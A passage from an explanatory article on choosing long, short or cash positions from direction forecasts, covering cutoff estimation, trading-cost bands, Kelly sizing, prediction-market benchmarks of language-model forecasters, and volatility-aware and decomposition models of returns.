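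The real errors are probably larger, because financial returns have more extreme values than a half-normal distribution allows. If the sizes followed an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, the standard error after 36 months would be about eight points. A single crash can also shift the estimate a long way. Suppose that an investor has seen 18 falls averaging 4% and then the asset loses 20% in a month. The estimate of L goes from 4% to 4.84% and the cutoff from 0.571 to 0.617. With 180 earlier falls, the same crash would move the cutoff by only half a point. (A long record helps only if old returns are still a good guide to the relative size of gains and losses.)

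Estimating a cutoff is still easier than estimating the average return. An estimate of the average return is uncertain because the number of rises in the record and the sizes of the returns both depend on luck. For normal returns with a mean near zero, the number of rises accounts for about 64% of the variance of the estimate and the sizes for the other 36%. Only the sizes add error to the estimated cutoff. The investor replaces the count of past rises with the forecast p, which is an improvement if the forecast is better than the base rate.

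The alternative is to skip the estimation and use a cutoff of 0.50. This has no sampling error, but on the normal approximation the true cutoff for the S&P 500 is 3.7 points below one half. The error in an estimated cutoff is typically larger than that until the investor has nearly nine years of data, so the estimate is the better choice only after that. In the running example, where the true cutoff is seven points above one half, the estimate becomes the better choice after a little over two years. For the Italian index, whose cutoff is within a point of one half, it would take more than three hundred years.

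## Adding cash, trading costs and variable position size

So far the investor has had to be either long or short, even in a month when the forecast is almost exactly at the cutoff. Real investors can also hold cash and choose the size of their positions, and they pay to trade. Each of these changes the best position for a given p.

### Cash as a third choice

Suppose the investor can also hold cash, which always earns zero because returns here are excess returns. A risk-neutral investor has no use for cash, because whenever the long position loses on average, the short position gains the same amount. Cash is useful to a risk-averse investor because it carries no risk. The last section showed that risk aversion cancels, or nearly cancels, out of the choice between two equally risky positions, but it does not cancel out of the choice between cash and either position.

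Take the exponential utility function −e^(−Aw) again, with a starting wealth of 1. After dividing by e^(−A), the long position beats cash when

p × e^(−AG) + (1 − p) × e^(AL) < 1

and solving for p gives

Long beats cash when p > (e^(AL) − 1) / (e^(AL) − e^(−AG))

Short beats cash when p < (1 − e^(−AL)) / (e^(AG) − e^(−AL))

In the running example, where G is 3% and L is 4%, an investor with an A of 3 should go long when the probability of a positive return is above 0.597, go short when it is below 0.546 and hold cash in between.

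| A | Cutoff without cash | Go short below | Go long above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.563 | 0.580 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.546 | 0.597 |
| 10 | 0.574 | 0.485 | 0.655 |

At p = 0.572, the two-action rule makes this investor take a position with an average return of zero and a standard deviation of about 3.5% a month. When A is 3, that is as bad as a certain loss of 0.18% a month. When A is 10, the range of p in which the investor holds cash covers nearly all the forecasts that models of monthly returns tend to produce.

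There is a simple approximation for the width of the range. The long position earns (G + L)(p − c) on average. An investor with exponential utility will give up about A/2 times the variance to avoid a risk, and near the cutoff the variance is about G × L. Setting the two equal, the range extends on each side of c by

A × G × L / (2(G + L))

For an A of 3 this is 2.6 percentage points. If all the moves were ten times smaller, the range would be ten times narrower, so cash matters more to someone who holds positions for months than for a day. Variation in the size of returns widens the range. With the half-normal sizes of the last section, the variance is 1.57 times as large, and the range for an A of 3 becomes roughly 0.53 to 0.61.

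Levy and Lopes's risk penalties had no effect on the choice between long and short, but they would largely determine whether to trade if the investor could hold cash. With the penalties of 1.0 and 1.5 from the earlier payoff table, the long position has positive utility only when p is above 0.733 and the short position only when p is below 0.385, so the investor would almost never trade. The penalties are this large because they are proportional to the standard deviation, which for monthly returns is far larger than the variance.

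### Trading costs and the two cutoffs

Trading costs make the best action depend on the position the investor already has. In Chronopoulos and colleagues' payoff table, switching multiplies the investor's wealth by (1 − τm)(1 − τf), where τm is the cost of trading stocks and τf the cost of trading bonds, and keeping the current position costs nothing. They estimate a one-way cost of 0.024% and round it up to 0.03%, so each switch between the S&P 500 and Treasury bills costs about 0.06%.

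The same idea is easier to follow with equal long and short positions. Let the cost be 0.10% per unit traded. An investor who is short has to buy one unit to close the short position and another to go long, which costs 0.20%. The advantage of long over short is 2(G + L)(p − c), so the investor should switch from short to long when

2(G + L)(p − c) > 2 × 0.10%, or p > c + 0.10%/(G + L)

An investor who is already long faces the same cost in the other direction and should switch to short when p < c − 0.10%/(G + L). In the running example, 0.10/7 is 0.014, so the two cutoffs are 0.586 and 0.557. Exponential utility with an A of 3 gives the same two numbers to three decimals. Between them the investor keeps the current position, whichever it is. (Chronopoulos and colleagues print this no-trade condition with the two cutoffs exchanged. No probability could satisfy it in that form, since the cutoff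 for entering is the higher one.)

Here is what the band does to an investor who starts out short and sees six forecasts near the cutoff:

| Month | p | Position with one cutoff (0.571) | Position with two cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | Long | Long |
| 2 | 0.565 | Short | Long |
| 3 | 0.575 | Long | Long |
| 4 | 0.560 | Short | Long |
| 5 | 0.580 | Long | Long |
| 6 | 0.550 | Short | Short |

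With one cutoff the investor switches every month and pays 1.2% in trading costs, compared with two switches and 0.4% with two cutoffs. Holding the wrong position in months 2 and 4 costs a total of 0.25% on average, so using two cutoffs saves about 0.55% over the half-year.

This treatment is approximate because it is based on a single period. It counts the whole cost of a switch against one month's gain, although the new position may last much longer. Suppose the investor is short and the forecast will stay at 0.575 for six months. Going long gains 0.05% in the first month, less than the 0.20% cost, so the one-period rule stays short. Over six months the gain is 0.30%, which exceeds the cost, so switching is better. The band should therefore be narrower when forecasts are more persistent. The one-period band is about right only if each month's forecast is unrelated to the last and the forecasts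 scatter evenly around the cutoff.

The problem is worse for daily trading, because the cost stays the same while the gain per period shrinks. The daily returns in Chronopoulos and colleagues' data have a standard deviation of 1.2%. If the returns were normally distributed, the average rise and the average fall would each be a little under 1%, and a cost of 0.06% would put the two cutoffs about three percentage points either side of c. Their forecasts depend on volatility, which changes slowly, so a band based on one-day gains is probably too wide for them.

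Costs can also differ between long and short positions. Someone who sells a borrowed share pays a fee for as long as the short position lasts. A fee of 0.10% a month makes the short position worse in both states and lowers the cutoff by 0.10/14, to 0.564. The cutoff also moves when the long and short positions differ in size. In the version of their test that allows short selling, Chronopoulos and colleagues put 150% of wealth into the index when the forecast favors a rise and sell short 100% when it does not. The long position is then riskier, so with an A of 3, and ignoring interest and trading costs, the cutoff in the running example rises from 0.572 to 0.585.

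An investor who can hold cash and pays trading costs needs four cutoffs. With A = 3 and a cost of 0.10% per unit, someone in cash should go long when p is above 0.611 and short when p is below 0.531. Someone already long should sell only when p falls below 0.583, and someone already short should buy back only when p rises above 0.560.

### Letting the size vary

The cash range exists because the bet was all or nothing. If position size can vary, an investor who finds a full position too risky at p = 0.58 can take a smaller one. Let f be the fraction of wealth in the position, negative for a short. The usual utility function for this problem is the logarithm of wealth. As Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) explain in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, maximizing it is the same as maximizing the growth rate of wealth. The resulting rule is called the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by J. L.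 Kelly.

The investor chooses f to maximize

p × ln(1 + fG) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − fL)

Setting the slope with respect to f to zero gives pG(1 − fL) = (1 − p)L(1 + fG), and collecting the terms in f leaves

f = p/L − (1 − p)/G

The Kelly fraction is zero exactly when p equals the cutoff c = L/(G + L), positive when p is above c, and negative when p is below it. The binary rule therefore uses the sign of the Kelly fraction but not its size. The next table compares the two rules in the running example, with growth rates per month.

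| p | Kelly fraction f | Growth at f | Growth with a full position (f = 1 or −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55/0.04 − 0.45/0.03 = −1.25 | 0.093% | 0.090% |
| 0.58 | 0.58/0.04 − 0.42/0.03 = 0.50 | 0.015% | 0.000% |
| 0.60 | 0.60/0.04 − 0.40/0.03 = 1.67 | 0.168% | 0.141% |

At 0.58 the full position is twice the Kelly fraction, which brings the growth rate back to about zero. The long position still has a positive average return, 0.06% a month, but volatility offsets it. At 0.55 and 0.60 the binary rule achieves most of the available growth.

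Fractions above 1 mean borrowing, which is easy with futures. They arise partly because the calculation treats every rise as 3% and every fall as 4%. That simplification had little effect on the cutoff, but it understates the variance and so overstates the Kelly fraction, which is roughly the average return divided by the variance. If the sizes of rises and falls are half-normal, the fraction at p = 0.60 is about 1.1 instead of 1.67.

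Once the size is free, risk aversion affects only the size. For exponential utility the same calculation gives

f = ln[pG / ((1 − p)L)] / (A(G + L))

A appears only in the denominator, so it changes the size of the position but not its side. At p = 0.60 the best fraction is 0.56 for A = 3 and 0.17 for A = 10. At p = 0.55 the fractions are −0.41 and −0.12. Both investors change sides at exactly 4/7, whereas with fixed positions the cutoff for exponential utility moved slightly with A. Risk aversion also has no effect on the side for any smooth utility function that rises with wealth and any return distribution. A very small position adds almost no risk, so its effect on expected utility is proportional to the average return. If the average return is positive, a small long position is better than none, and a risk-averse investor never does better by going short.

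Trading costs bring back the no-trade range, because even the first small purchase must have an expected return above its trading cost. At a cost of 0.10% per unit, an investor starting from cash should buy only if (G + L)(p − c) is above 0.10%, which requires p above 0.586, and should short only if p is below 0.557.

### Betting less when the estimates are uncertain

The Kelly fraction assumes that p, G and L are known, but in practice the investor has to estimate them. Errors in these estimates affect the size of a bet more than its direction. Overestimating p or G makes the position too large, and as the position grows, the loss from betting too much increases faster than the gain.

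Alzahrani (2026), in *Say, Echo, Do*, includes a short proof of how much to cut the bet. Let an asset have an average return of μ and a variance of σ². The growth rate at a fraction f is about fμ − f²σ²/2, so the best f is μ/σ². The investor doesn't know μ. Instead there is an estimate that is right on average and has a standard error of s, and the investor bets k times the fraction it implies. The average square of the estimate is μ² + s², so

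Average growth = [kμ² − k²(μ² + s²)/2] / σ²

This is largest when μ² = k(μ² + s²), which gives

k = μ²/(μ² + s²) = SNR/(1 + SNR)

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, μ²/s². If the error is as large as the average return, k is one half, and an investor who bets the full amount has zero growth on average. With a larger error, betting the full amount loses money.

In the running example at p = 0.60, μ is 0.2% a month. Since μ is (G + L)(p − c), an error of one percentage point in p or in the cutoff c moves the estimate by 0.07%. The last section found that the standard error of the cutoff is about two points after 360 months of data and about six after 36. Even if the forecaster's p were perfect, the error in the cutoff would therefore give the estimate of μ a standard error of about 0.14% a month after 360 months and about 0.42% after 36.

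| Error in p − c | Shrinkage factor k | Monthly growth with k = 1 | Monthly growth with the best k |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.17% | 0.17% |
| 2 points | 0.67 | 0.09% | 0.11% |
| 6 points | 0.18 | −0.58% | 0.03% |

With three years of data, the investor should bet less than a fifth of the Kelly fraction. However, k depends on μ, which the investor doesn't know. In practice, the investor can replace μ with the typical size of the average return over many past forecasts, though that is also an estimate. Shrinkage never switches the position between long and short, because k is always positive.

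Easley and colleagues prove that even slightly wrong probabilities can eventually ruin an investor in a market where everyone tries to maximize growth. A Bayesian investor, who updates the probabilities of a set of candidate models as evidence arrives, does very well if the set includes the true model. If every candidate is wrong, however small the error, the investor's share of total wealth almost surely goes to zero in competition with an algorithm that steadily adjusts towards whatever has worked best. This happens over the very long run, and it takes longer when the error is smaller.

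### Prediction markets, where the payoffs are known

Most of the difficulty with the cutoff has come from estimating G and L. In a prediction market, the price determines both, so neither has to be estimated. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not, so someone who buys at a price q gains 1 − q or loses q. The cutoff L/(G + L) is therefore q/(1 − q + q) = q, the market price.

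*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) uses this in Prophet Arena, the benchmark it introduces to test how well language models forecast real events. The events come from Kalshi, a US exchange, and three quarters of them are in sports. Every model receives the same news and market prices and gives a probability for each contract. The benchmark then simulates a $1 bet on each contract, buying Yes if the model's probability is above the price and No if it is below.

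In an example from the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, OpenAI's o3-mini estimated that Toronto FC had a 30% chance of winning a soccer match when a Yes contract cost 11 cents. The rule buys Yes even though the model's estimate implied that Toronto would probably not win, much as the running example shorts an asset that will probably rise. Toronto won, and each dollar bet returned about nine dollars.

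Yang and colleagues also describe a version in which the bettor divides the dollar between Yes and No according to a risk-aversion parameter, γ, that runs from 0 to 1. At γ = 0 the whole dollar goes on the side that the price undervalues. At γ = 1, which is log utility, the bettor puts p on Yes and 1 − p on No, whatever the price. One Yes contract and one No contract together cost $1 and always pay $1, so a matched pair is the same as cash. In the Toronto case, 30 cents on Yes and 70 cents on No is therefore equivalent to keeping about 79 cents and betting 21 cents on Yes. This matches the Kelly fraction, which for a contract simplifies to (p − q)/(1 − q), or 0.19/0.89. At γ = 0.5 the net bet on Yes is about 55 cents.

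The published returns are for γ = 0, the all-in version, and cover 1,367 events that ended before October 11, 2025. All 23 models lost money, with different settings of the same model counted separately.

| Forecaster | Average squared error (lower is better) | Average return on $1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.184 | 0.943 (± 0.042) |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.899 (± 0.043) |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.864 (± 0.052) |
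| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | 0.982 (± 0.093) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.303 | 0.884 (± 0.058) |

GPT-5 was the most accurate forecaster, slightly ahead of the market, but still lost about 6 cents per dollar. DeepSeek-R1 was by far the least accurate but lost less than Grok-4. A forecast equal to the market price gives no reason to bet, but the benchmark still places the bets in the market's row because it has no cash option. Holding cash would have beaten every model on average, although for several models the margin of error includes breaking even.

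Betting a fixed amount on every contract puts the same stake on a one-point disagreement with the market as on a forty-point one. The Kelly fraction grows with the disagreement, but it is too large when the forecast is overconfident. Yang and colleagues construct a case in which the true probability is 0.60 and the price is 0.50. A forecaster who says 0.90 is far too confident but buys the right side, and gains 10 cents per contract on average. Under the Kelly rule, the same forecaster would stake 80% of wealth, whereas the true probability gives a stake of 20%. Over many such bets, wealth would shrink by about a quarter per bet.

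Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, look for a bet size that avoids both problems. The paper shares several of its authors with the Prophet Arena study. In its simplest form, the rule is to buy a number of contracts proportional to p − q, with a negative number meaning No contracts. Let o be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Then the profit on 2(p − q) contracts is

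2(p − q)(o − q) = [(q − o)² − (p − o)²] + (p − q)²

The bracket is the amount by which the forecast's squared error is lower than the market's, and the last term is never negative. Total profit before costs over many contracts must therefore be positive if the forecaster is more accurate than the market by this measure. For example, suppose three contracts cost 50 cents each, the forecasts are 0.55, 0.55 and 0.90, and the outcomes are no, no and yes. Buying one of each loses 50 cents, while buying 0.05, 0.05 and 0.40 of a contract gains 15 cents.

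The Kelly rule has no such guarantee. Gu and colleagues give an example with three possible outcomes in which the forecaster is closer to the truth than the market, yet the Kelly bets lose 28% of the stake on average. In their tests on thousands of forecasts by AI models, their own rule was the only one that reliably turned accuracy into profit. Its guarantee covers only whether there is a profit, so another rule may still earn more. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) finds that, with the same forecaster, a replay of past markets gave better results when explicit rules for choosing bets, sizing them and limiting risk were applied together, though the sample is modest.

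Prediction markets have a no-trade band too. The agent instructions in *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), a framework for testing trading agents on past data, give Kalshi's fee for an immediate order as 7% × price × (1 − price), or 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract. If Yes and No each cost 51 cents, a bettor who holds until the contract settles should buy Yes only when p is above about 0.53 and No only when p is below about 0.47. Gu and colleagues derive the same kind of band from the gap between the two prices. They also traded real money on Kalshi with their rule for a month and made a profit after fees, which is encouraging, but the trial was short.

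Other models that traded with real money did much worse. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. The models chose their own trades and sizes, with no more than 15% of the account in any one market. All six lost between 16.0% and 30.8%. On Polymarket, another exchange, where the models could search for markets themselves, the same six lost only 1.1% on average over a shorter period. Four newer models joined for the last few days with simulated money, and one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no trades on Kalshi.

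## When the size of gains and losses changes over time

A prediction market contract has fixed payoffs, but an asset's typical gains and losses change from month to month. This matters for the cutoff because of an identity that holds for any asset:

Expected return = pG − (1 − p)L

The values of p, G and L all have to refer to the same month and use the same information. For a decision at the end of March, G is the expected gain if April's return is positive and L is the expected loss if it is negative, both given what the investor knows in March. With these values, p is above L/(G + L) exactly when the expected return is positive. The recipe that averages all past gains and losses combines this month's p with G and L from the whole record, so p can be below the cutoff even when the expected return is positive.

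A change in volatility does not affect the correct cutoff if the average rise and the average fall change in proportion, but the cutoff moves if their ratio changes. In the running example, rises average 3% and falls average 4%, so the cutoff is 0.571. If falls this month are likely to average only 2.5%, while rises still average 3%, the correct cutoff is 2.5/5.5, or 0.455. At p = 0.55 the long position then earns 0.525% on average, but an investor who uses the old cutoff goes short.

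### Predictable direction with a constant average return

*Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics* (Christoffersen and Diebold, working paper 2003, journal version 2006) works out the consequences of the formula p = Φ(μ/σ). If volatility σ is predictable, so is p, even if the average return μ is a nonzero constant. When μ is positive, higher volatility widens the distribution around the same center, so more of it is below zero and p falls. If μ were zero, half of the distribution would be below zero at any volatility, and p would stay at 0.5.

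How well changing volatility predicts the sign of a return depends on the horizon. Christoffersen and Diebold simulated prices from a standard model of changing volatility and measured the correlation between the forecast p and the sign of the return that followed. The correlation was highest over two to three months, but even then it was below about 0.1. Over one day, the average return is too small for volatility to change p much. In their simulation, the average daily return is 0.037% with a standard deviation of 0.77%, so p is 0.519, and doubling the volatility lowers it only to 0.510. Over a year, the average return is large, but today's volatility poorly predicts the volatility of the whole year. With their settings, about two thirds of a deviation of variance from its average remains after 50 trading days, and only 13% after 250.

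For evidence from real prices, they used the VIX, an index of the volatility implied by option prices. They fitted an equation for the chance that the S&P 100 would beat Treasury bills over the next 30 days, using daily data from 1986 to 2003. The estimated probability ranged from 51% during the 1987 crash to 72% in the mid-1990s. They fitted the equation to the whole period at once, so these estimates are in-sample, but a range of 21 percentage points is wide for a direction forecast.

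None of that movement is a reason to change position, because under the theory the average return stays positive. The correct cutoff moves with p and is always μ/(G + L) below it, where G and L are that month's values.

Christoffersen and Diebold suggest using this kind of forecast to trade digital options, which pay a fixed sum if the price ends above a set level. The size of the move doesn't affect the payoff, so p alone determines the option's value, as with a contract on Kalshi.

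### A case where the pooled cutoff fails

This example is a new calculation from their formula. An asset has an average return of 0.5% a month. Its volatility is 1% in calm months and 10% in turbulent ones. The two kinds of month are equally common, and the investor knows which kind is coming.

| | Calm months | Turbulent months | All months pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive return | 0.691 | 0.520 | 0.606 |
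| G | 1.01% | 8.16% | 4.08% |
| L | 0.64% | 7.80% | 5.00% |
| Cutoff | 0.388 | 0.489 | 0.551 |
| Average return, long | +0.5% | +0.5% | +0.5% |

The investor is always long when using a separate cutoff for each kind of month. With the pooled cutoff of 0.551, the investor is long in calm months and short in turbulent ones, and loses an average of 0.5% in each turbulent month. The average return with the pooled cutoff is zero over the whole record, compared with 0.5% a month from holding the asset.

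The average rise is larger than the average fall in both calm and turbulent months, but smaller when the two kinds of month are pooled. Turbulent months supply 61% of the falls but only 43% of the rises, so their large moves raise the average fall more than the average rise. Using the pooled averages with p = 0.520, the investor calculates an expected return of −0.28% for a turbulent month, when the true figure is +0.5%.

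The example is extreme, because under these assumptions the pooled cutoff leads to a short position only if turbulent volatility is at least six and a half times calm volatility. If it is only three times as high, the pooled cutoff is 0.477 and p in turbulent months is 0.566, so the investor stays long. This error alone probably wouldn't cause an investor to short a stock index by mistake. The earlier estimate of the S&P 500's cutoff was 0.463, and Christoffersen and Diebold's lowest probability for the similar S&P 100 was 0.51. The margin is smaller for assets with a lower average return. If the average is 0.05% a month and turbulent volatility is three times calm volatility, p in turbulent months exceeds the pooled cutoff by less than one percentage point, while the estimated cutoff has a standard error of about two points even after 360 months.

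Turbulence can still be a good reason to hold less of the asset. The Kelly fraction is roughly the average return divided by the variance, so it is a hundred times smaller in turbulent months than in calm ones, but positive in both. An investor with exponential utility and a risk aversion of 3 who can only take a full position or hold cash should choose cash in turbulent months, because the risk is as bad as a certain loss of about 1.5% and the position earns only 0.5% on average. Going short would carry the same risk and lose money on average.

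The investor could estimate a separate cutoff for each kind of month, but each estimate would then use fewer months. With 360 months, half of them turbulent, the turbulent cutoff has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The true cutoff is only 3.1 points below p, so there is still about a 13% chance that the estimate is above p and the investor goes short in every turbulent month.

Another repair, which uses all the data, is to divide each past return by the volatility forecast for its month and then average the scaled rises and falls. In the example, the cutoff becomes 0.439, which is below p in both kinds of month. Scaling also suits investors who, like Levy and Lopes, take smaller positions in volatile assets, because the scaled returns are closer to what their positions earn.

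### Modeling the sign and the size together

A more thorough repair is to forecast this month's G and L along with p. Anatolyev and Gospodinov (2010), in *Modeling financial return dynamics via decomposition*, start from the fact that a return is its absolute size multiplied by its sign. Their method has three parts:

1. A model for the size forecasts the average absolute return, ψ, from its own past values, last month's return and other predictors. The actual size is ψ multiplied by a random factor that is always positive and averages one.
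2. A model for the sign forecasts p from last month's sign and a set of predictors, which need not be the same ones.
3. A copula, a function that ties two distributions together into a joint distribution, describes whether large moves are more likely to be rises or falls.

The return forecast is then 2ξ − ψ, where ξ is the average return with every fall counted as zero. Since ξ = pG and ψ = pG + (1 − p)L, the forecast equals pG − (1 − p)L, as in the identity. Together, the three parts give values of p, G and L for the coming month.

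If the sign and size of the return are independent given what the investor knows today, rises and falls have the same average size. G and L then both equal ψ, so the forecast simplifies to (2p − 1)ψ and the cutoff is one half. Any other cutoff comes from dependence between sign and size, which the copula has to model.

In the running example, a cutoff of 0.571 requires strong dependence between the direction and size of returns. Here p = 0.55, the sizes follow an exponential distribution with an average of 3.45%, and the Farlie-Gumbel-Morgenstern copula, one of several that researchers try, links direction and size. Its single parameter runs from −1 to 1, and zero means independence. A value of −0.58 gives a G of 3% and an L of 4%. The probability of a rise is then about 0.69 among the smallest moves and 0.41 among the largest.

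The sign and size of real returns seem much less dependent once the forecaster takes current conditions into account. In *Modeling Financial Return Dynamics by Decomposition*, an earlier version of the paper, Anatolyev and Gospodinov (2007) report that the sign and size of US stock returns are strongly correlated in the record as a whole but only very weakly dependent given the information available each month. The example with two volatilities has the same pattern. Its pooled G and L differ by a factor of 1.2, mostly because p is lower when moves are large, but they are nearly equal in turbulent months. In this example, assuming independence gives expected returns of 0.34% for calm months and 0.32% for turbulent ones, which are both too low but lead to the right position.

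Anatolyev and Gospodinov tested the method on US stock returns and found statistically and economically significant gains over the usual regression of returns on predictors. *Modeling return dynamics via decomposition* (2015), a set of blog notes on the paper, gives an illustration with the previous period's volatility as the predictor. A direct regression explains 0.39% of the variance of returns, and forecasting sign and size separately from the same predictor, assuming independence, explains 0.72%. The fit improves because multiplying the two forecasts lets the expected return depend on the square of volatility. Adding the previous return's sign, alone and multiplied by volatility, raises the figure to 1.21%. All three figures are small, and a fit to past data tends to overstate how well a model will forecast.

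Brou and Luger provide a stricter test by forecasting monthly S&P 500 excess returns out of sample from 1981 to 2021. They re-estimated models with one to eight predictors every month. By squared error, the plain regression was worse than the historical average at every number of predictors, while all the versions that separate sign and size beat the average with up to five. By absolute error, those versions beat it at every number of predictors. Brou and Luger's own version replaces the copula with a sign model that includes the size of the same month's move as a variable. They found no statistically significant difference between it and the copula versions, which fits the finding that the dependence is weak.

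They also tested a strategy of holding stocks when the forecast excess return was positive and Treasury bills otherwise, at a cost of 0.10% per switch. With three predictors, $1 grew to $182 using their version, about $165 using most of the copula versions and $113 using the plain regression, compared with $105 from holding stocks throughout. But the results varied a lot with the number of predictors. Their version did less well with four to six, and an investor in 1981 could not have known that three would turn out best.

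The method has also worked for currencies. *Foreign exchange predictability and the carry trade* (Anatolyev, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2017) applied it to monthly dollar exchange rates from 1976 to 2016, using a copula whose strength changes over time. The method predicted the direction of exchange rates better than a regression or a random walk, and trading on the sign of its return forecasts was more profitable after adjusting for risk.

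### Assets with rare, large falls

Volatility is not the only thing that separates p from the average return. A distribution is negatively skewed if its extreme losses are larger than its extreme gains, so that typical returns are above the average. Christoffersen and Diebold derive an approximate formula for p that includes skewness. When the average return is zero, it reduces to

p ≈ 0.5 − 0.066 × skewness

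With a skewness of −1, the asset has about a 57% chance of rising in any month and still earns nothing on average. If skewness changes over time, p changes with it, and so does the correct cutoff. Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, used this idea to forecast direction in developed stock markets and report some success. (Kurtosis measures how common extreme returns are.)

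Suppose that an asset gains 1% in 90% of months and loses 12% on average in the other 10%. Its average return is 0.90 × 1% − 0.10 × 12% = −0.3%, and the cutoff is 12/13, or 0.923. Even if a forecaster correctly gives the asset a 90% chance of rising, the investor should still go short, losing 1% in nine months out of ten. Going long is better only when the chance of a fall drops below 7.7%. Conversely, an asset that loses 1% in 90% of months and gains 12% in the rest is worth holding at p = 0.10.

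The cutoff is hard to estimate for such an asset because the investor would see only three or four falls in 36 months. The short position is correct only if L is above 9%, the value at which the cutoff equals 0.90. If the sizes of the falls follow an exponential distribution, there is about a 35% chance that four of them average less than 9%, in which case the investor goes long. A brief record with no falls gives no estimate of L. If the investor set L to zero, the cutoff would also be zero, and the investor would go long whatever the forecast.

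Lee, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Density Forecast of Financial Returns Using Decomposition and Maximum Entropy* that returns are negatively skewed, which they would not be if sign and size were independent. Their test on daily stock returns clearly rejects independence. For the asset above, the independence shortcut would give a cutoff of 0.50 and a long position almost every month.

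### When to forecast the average return directly

If the average return is constant, or nearly so, estimating it directly is simpler and more accurate than estimating p, G and L.

In the two-volatility example, a simple average of 36 months of returns has about a one in three chance of being negative, because the large swings in turbulent months dominate the average. Weighting each month by the inverse of its variance reduces the standard error from 1.2% to 0.23% and the chance of a negative estimate to less than 2%, so three years of data are enough to support a long position. But this works only if calm and turbulent months have the same average return, since nearly all the information comes from the calm ones.

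Lee and colleagues identify a further problem with forecasting the parts separately: multiplying two forecasts also multiplies their errors. In their daily data, the average return implied by the sign and size models fluctuated too much and was often implausibly far from the historical average. They adjusted the forecast distribution so that its mean equaled the historical average, which improved their forecasts of the whole distribution. Those forecasts matter for managing risk. For a long-or-short decision, though, the adjustment would remove any role for the direction forecast, because the investor would be long whenever the historical average was positive.

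Errors in p do the most damage in turbulent months. In the example, G + L is about 16% in a turbulent month, so an error of one percentage point in p changes the expected return by 0.16 percentage points. An error of just over three points would reverse the position, compared with 30 points in a calm month.

Those who favor direction models reply that forecasts of the average return also do badly. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Welch and Goyal in which none of 17 predictors forecast the average return better than its historical mean. The sign and size of returns are easier to predict, though not from the same variables. In Brou and Luger's data, the sign of the next return is most closely related to the short-term interest rate, and its size to the gap between the yields of riskier and safer corporate bonds.

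Han (2006) gives a second reason. In tests of a range of forecasting models, investors appeared to do better by predicting only the sign of the market's expected excess return and ignoring its size. This supports the choice between two positions more than it supports forecasting p, because the cutoff determines the sign of the expected return, which is different from the sign of the return itself. Christoffersen and Diebold (2002) warn in *Financial Asset Returns, Market Timing, and Volatility Dynamics*, an early draft of their paper, that focusing only on the sign can mislead investors, since timing the very large returns matters too.

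Which side is right for an asset depends on why its direction is predictable. A direction model could be valuable if p changes because the average return does, but if p changes only because volatility does, the model cannot improve on holding an asset whose average return is positive. An investor can check by calculating Φ(μ/σ) each month from the historical average return and a volatility forecast, and comparing it with the model's p. If the two move together, the model is mostly tracking volatility. A p well below Φ(μ/σ) is evidence for a short position, unless skewness explains the gap.

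## Updating the probability each period

A trend-following fund that buys whatever has risen over the past year assumes that past gains always predict further gains. But the relation may differ between assets, and it may weaken or reverse over time. Levy and Lopes therefore estimate it separately for each futures contract and revise the estimates every month. Their method comes from medical statistics, where McCormick, Raftery and colleagues used it in *Dynamic Logistic Regression and Dynamic Model Averaging for Binary Classification* (2012) to predict whether a child with appendicitis would have open or keyhole surgery, while keyhole surgery was spreading quickly.

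### A regression with drifting coefficients

The method starts from logistic regression, the standard way to relate a probability to predictors. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, so the regression works with its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)] = θ₀ + θ₁x

The predictor x measures momentum, for example as the sum of the asset's returns over the past twelve months. If θ₁ is positive, past gains raise the probability of a further gain. If θ₁ is negative, past gains lower that probability, which traders call reversal. A logit of 0 corresponds to a p of 0.50 and a logit of 0.30 to a p of 0.574. The cutoff L/(G + L) corresponds to a logit of ln(L/G). In the running example, G is 3% and L is 4%, so the investor goes long when the logit is above 0.288.

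In an ordinary regression the coefficients θ₀ and θ₁ are constants. Here they drift, so each coefficient's value in April is its value in March plus a random change that averages zero. The best estimate for April is therefore the estimate from March, but with a larger variance. To avoid modeling the size of the drift, McCormick and colleagues divide the variance by a forgetting factor λ that is slightly below one:

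Variance before April's return = variance after March's return / λ

This has the same effect as giving old observations less weight. With a λ of 0.99, a month from five years ago counts 55% as much as the latest month, and with 0.98 it counts 30% as much. The estimate is then effectively based on roughly 1/(1 − λ) months of data, which is 100 months for 0.99 and 50 for 0.98. With a λ of 1, every month counts equally. Every month, Levy and Lopes choose whichever of 0.98, 0.99 and 1 best fits the latest sign. McCormick and colleagues choose only between forgetting and not forgetting, and found that the exact value of λ had little effect on their results.

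Forgetting prevents the estimates from ever becoming precise. Suppose x is scaled so that its average square is one. When p is near one half, each month adds about 0.25 to the information about θ₁ (the reciprocal of its variance), while forgetting removes a fraction 1 − λ of the total. They balance when the information is 0.25/(1 − λ). With a λ of 0.99 this is 25, so the variance settles near 0.04 and the standard error near 0.20, however long the record is.

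### One update by hand

Suppose that the model has one predictor and no intercept. The estimate of θ₁ is 0.20, its variance after forgetting is 0.04, and x is 1.5. The update for April goes as follows:

1. The logit is 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.30, so p is 0.574. This is just above the cutoff of 0.571, and the investor goes long.
2. April's return is negative. The forecast error is the outcome, 1 for a rise and 0 for a fall, minus p, so it is −0.574.
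3. The coefficient changes by error × x / [1/variance + p(1 − p)x²], which is −0.862/(25 + 0.55) = −0.034. The new estimate is 0.166.
4. The new variance is 1/25.55 = 0.0391. Dividing by a λ of 0.99 gives 0.0395 for May.

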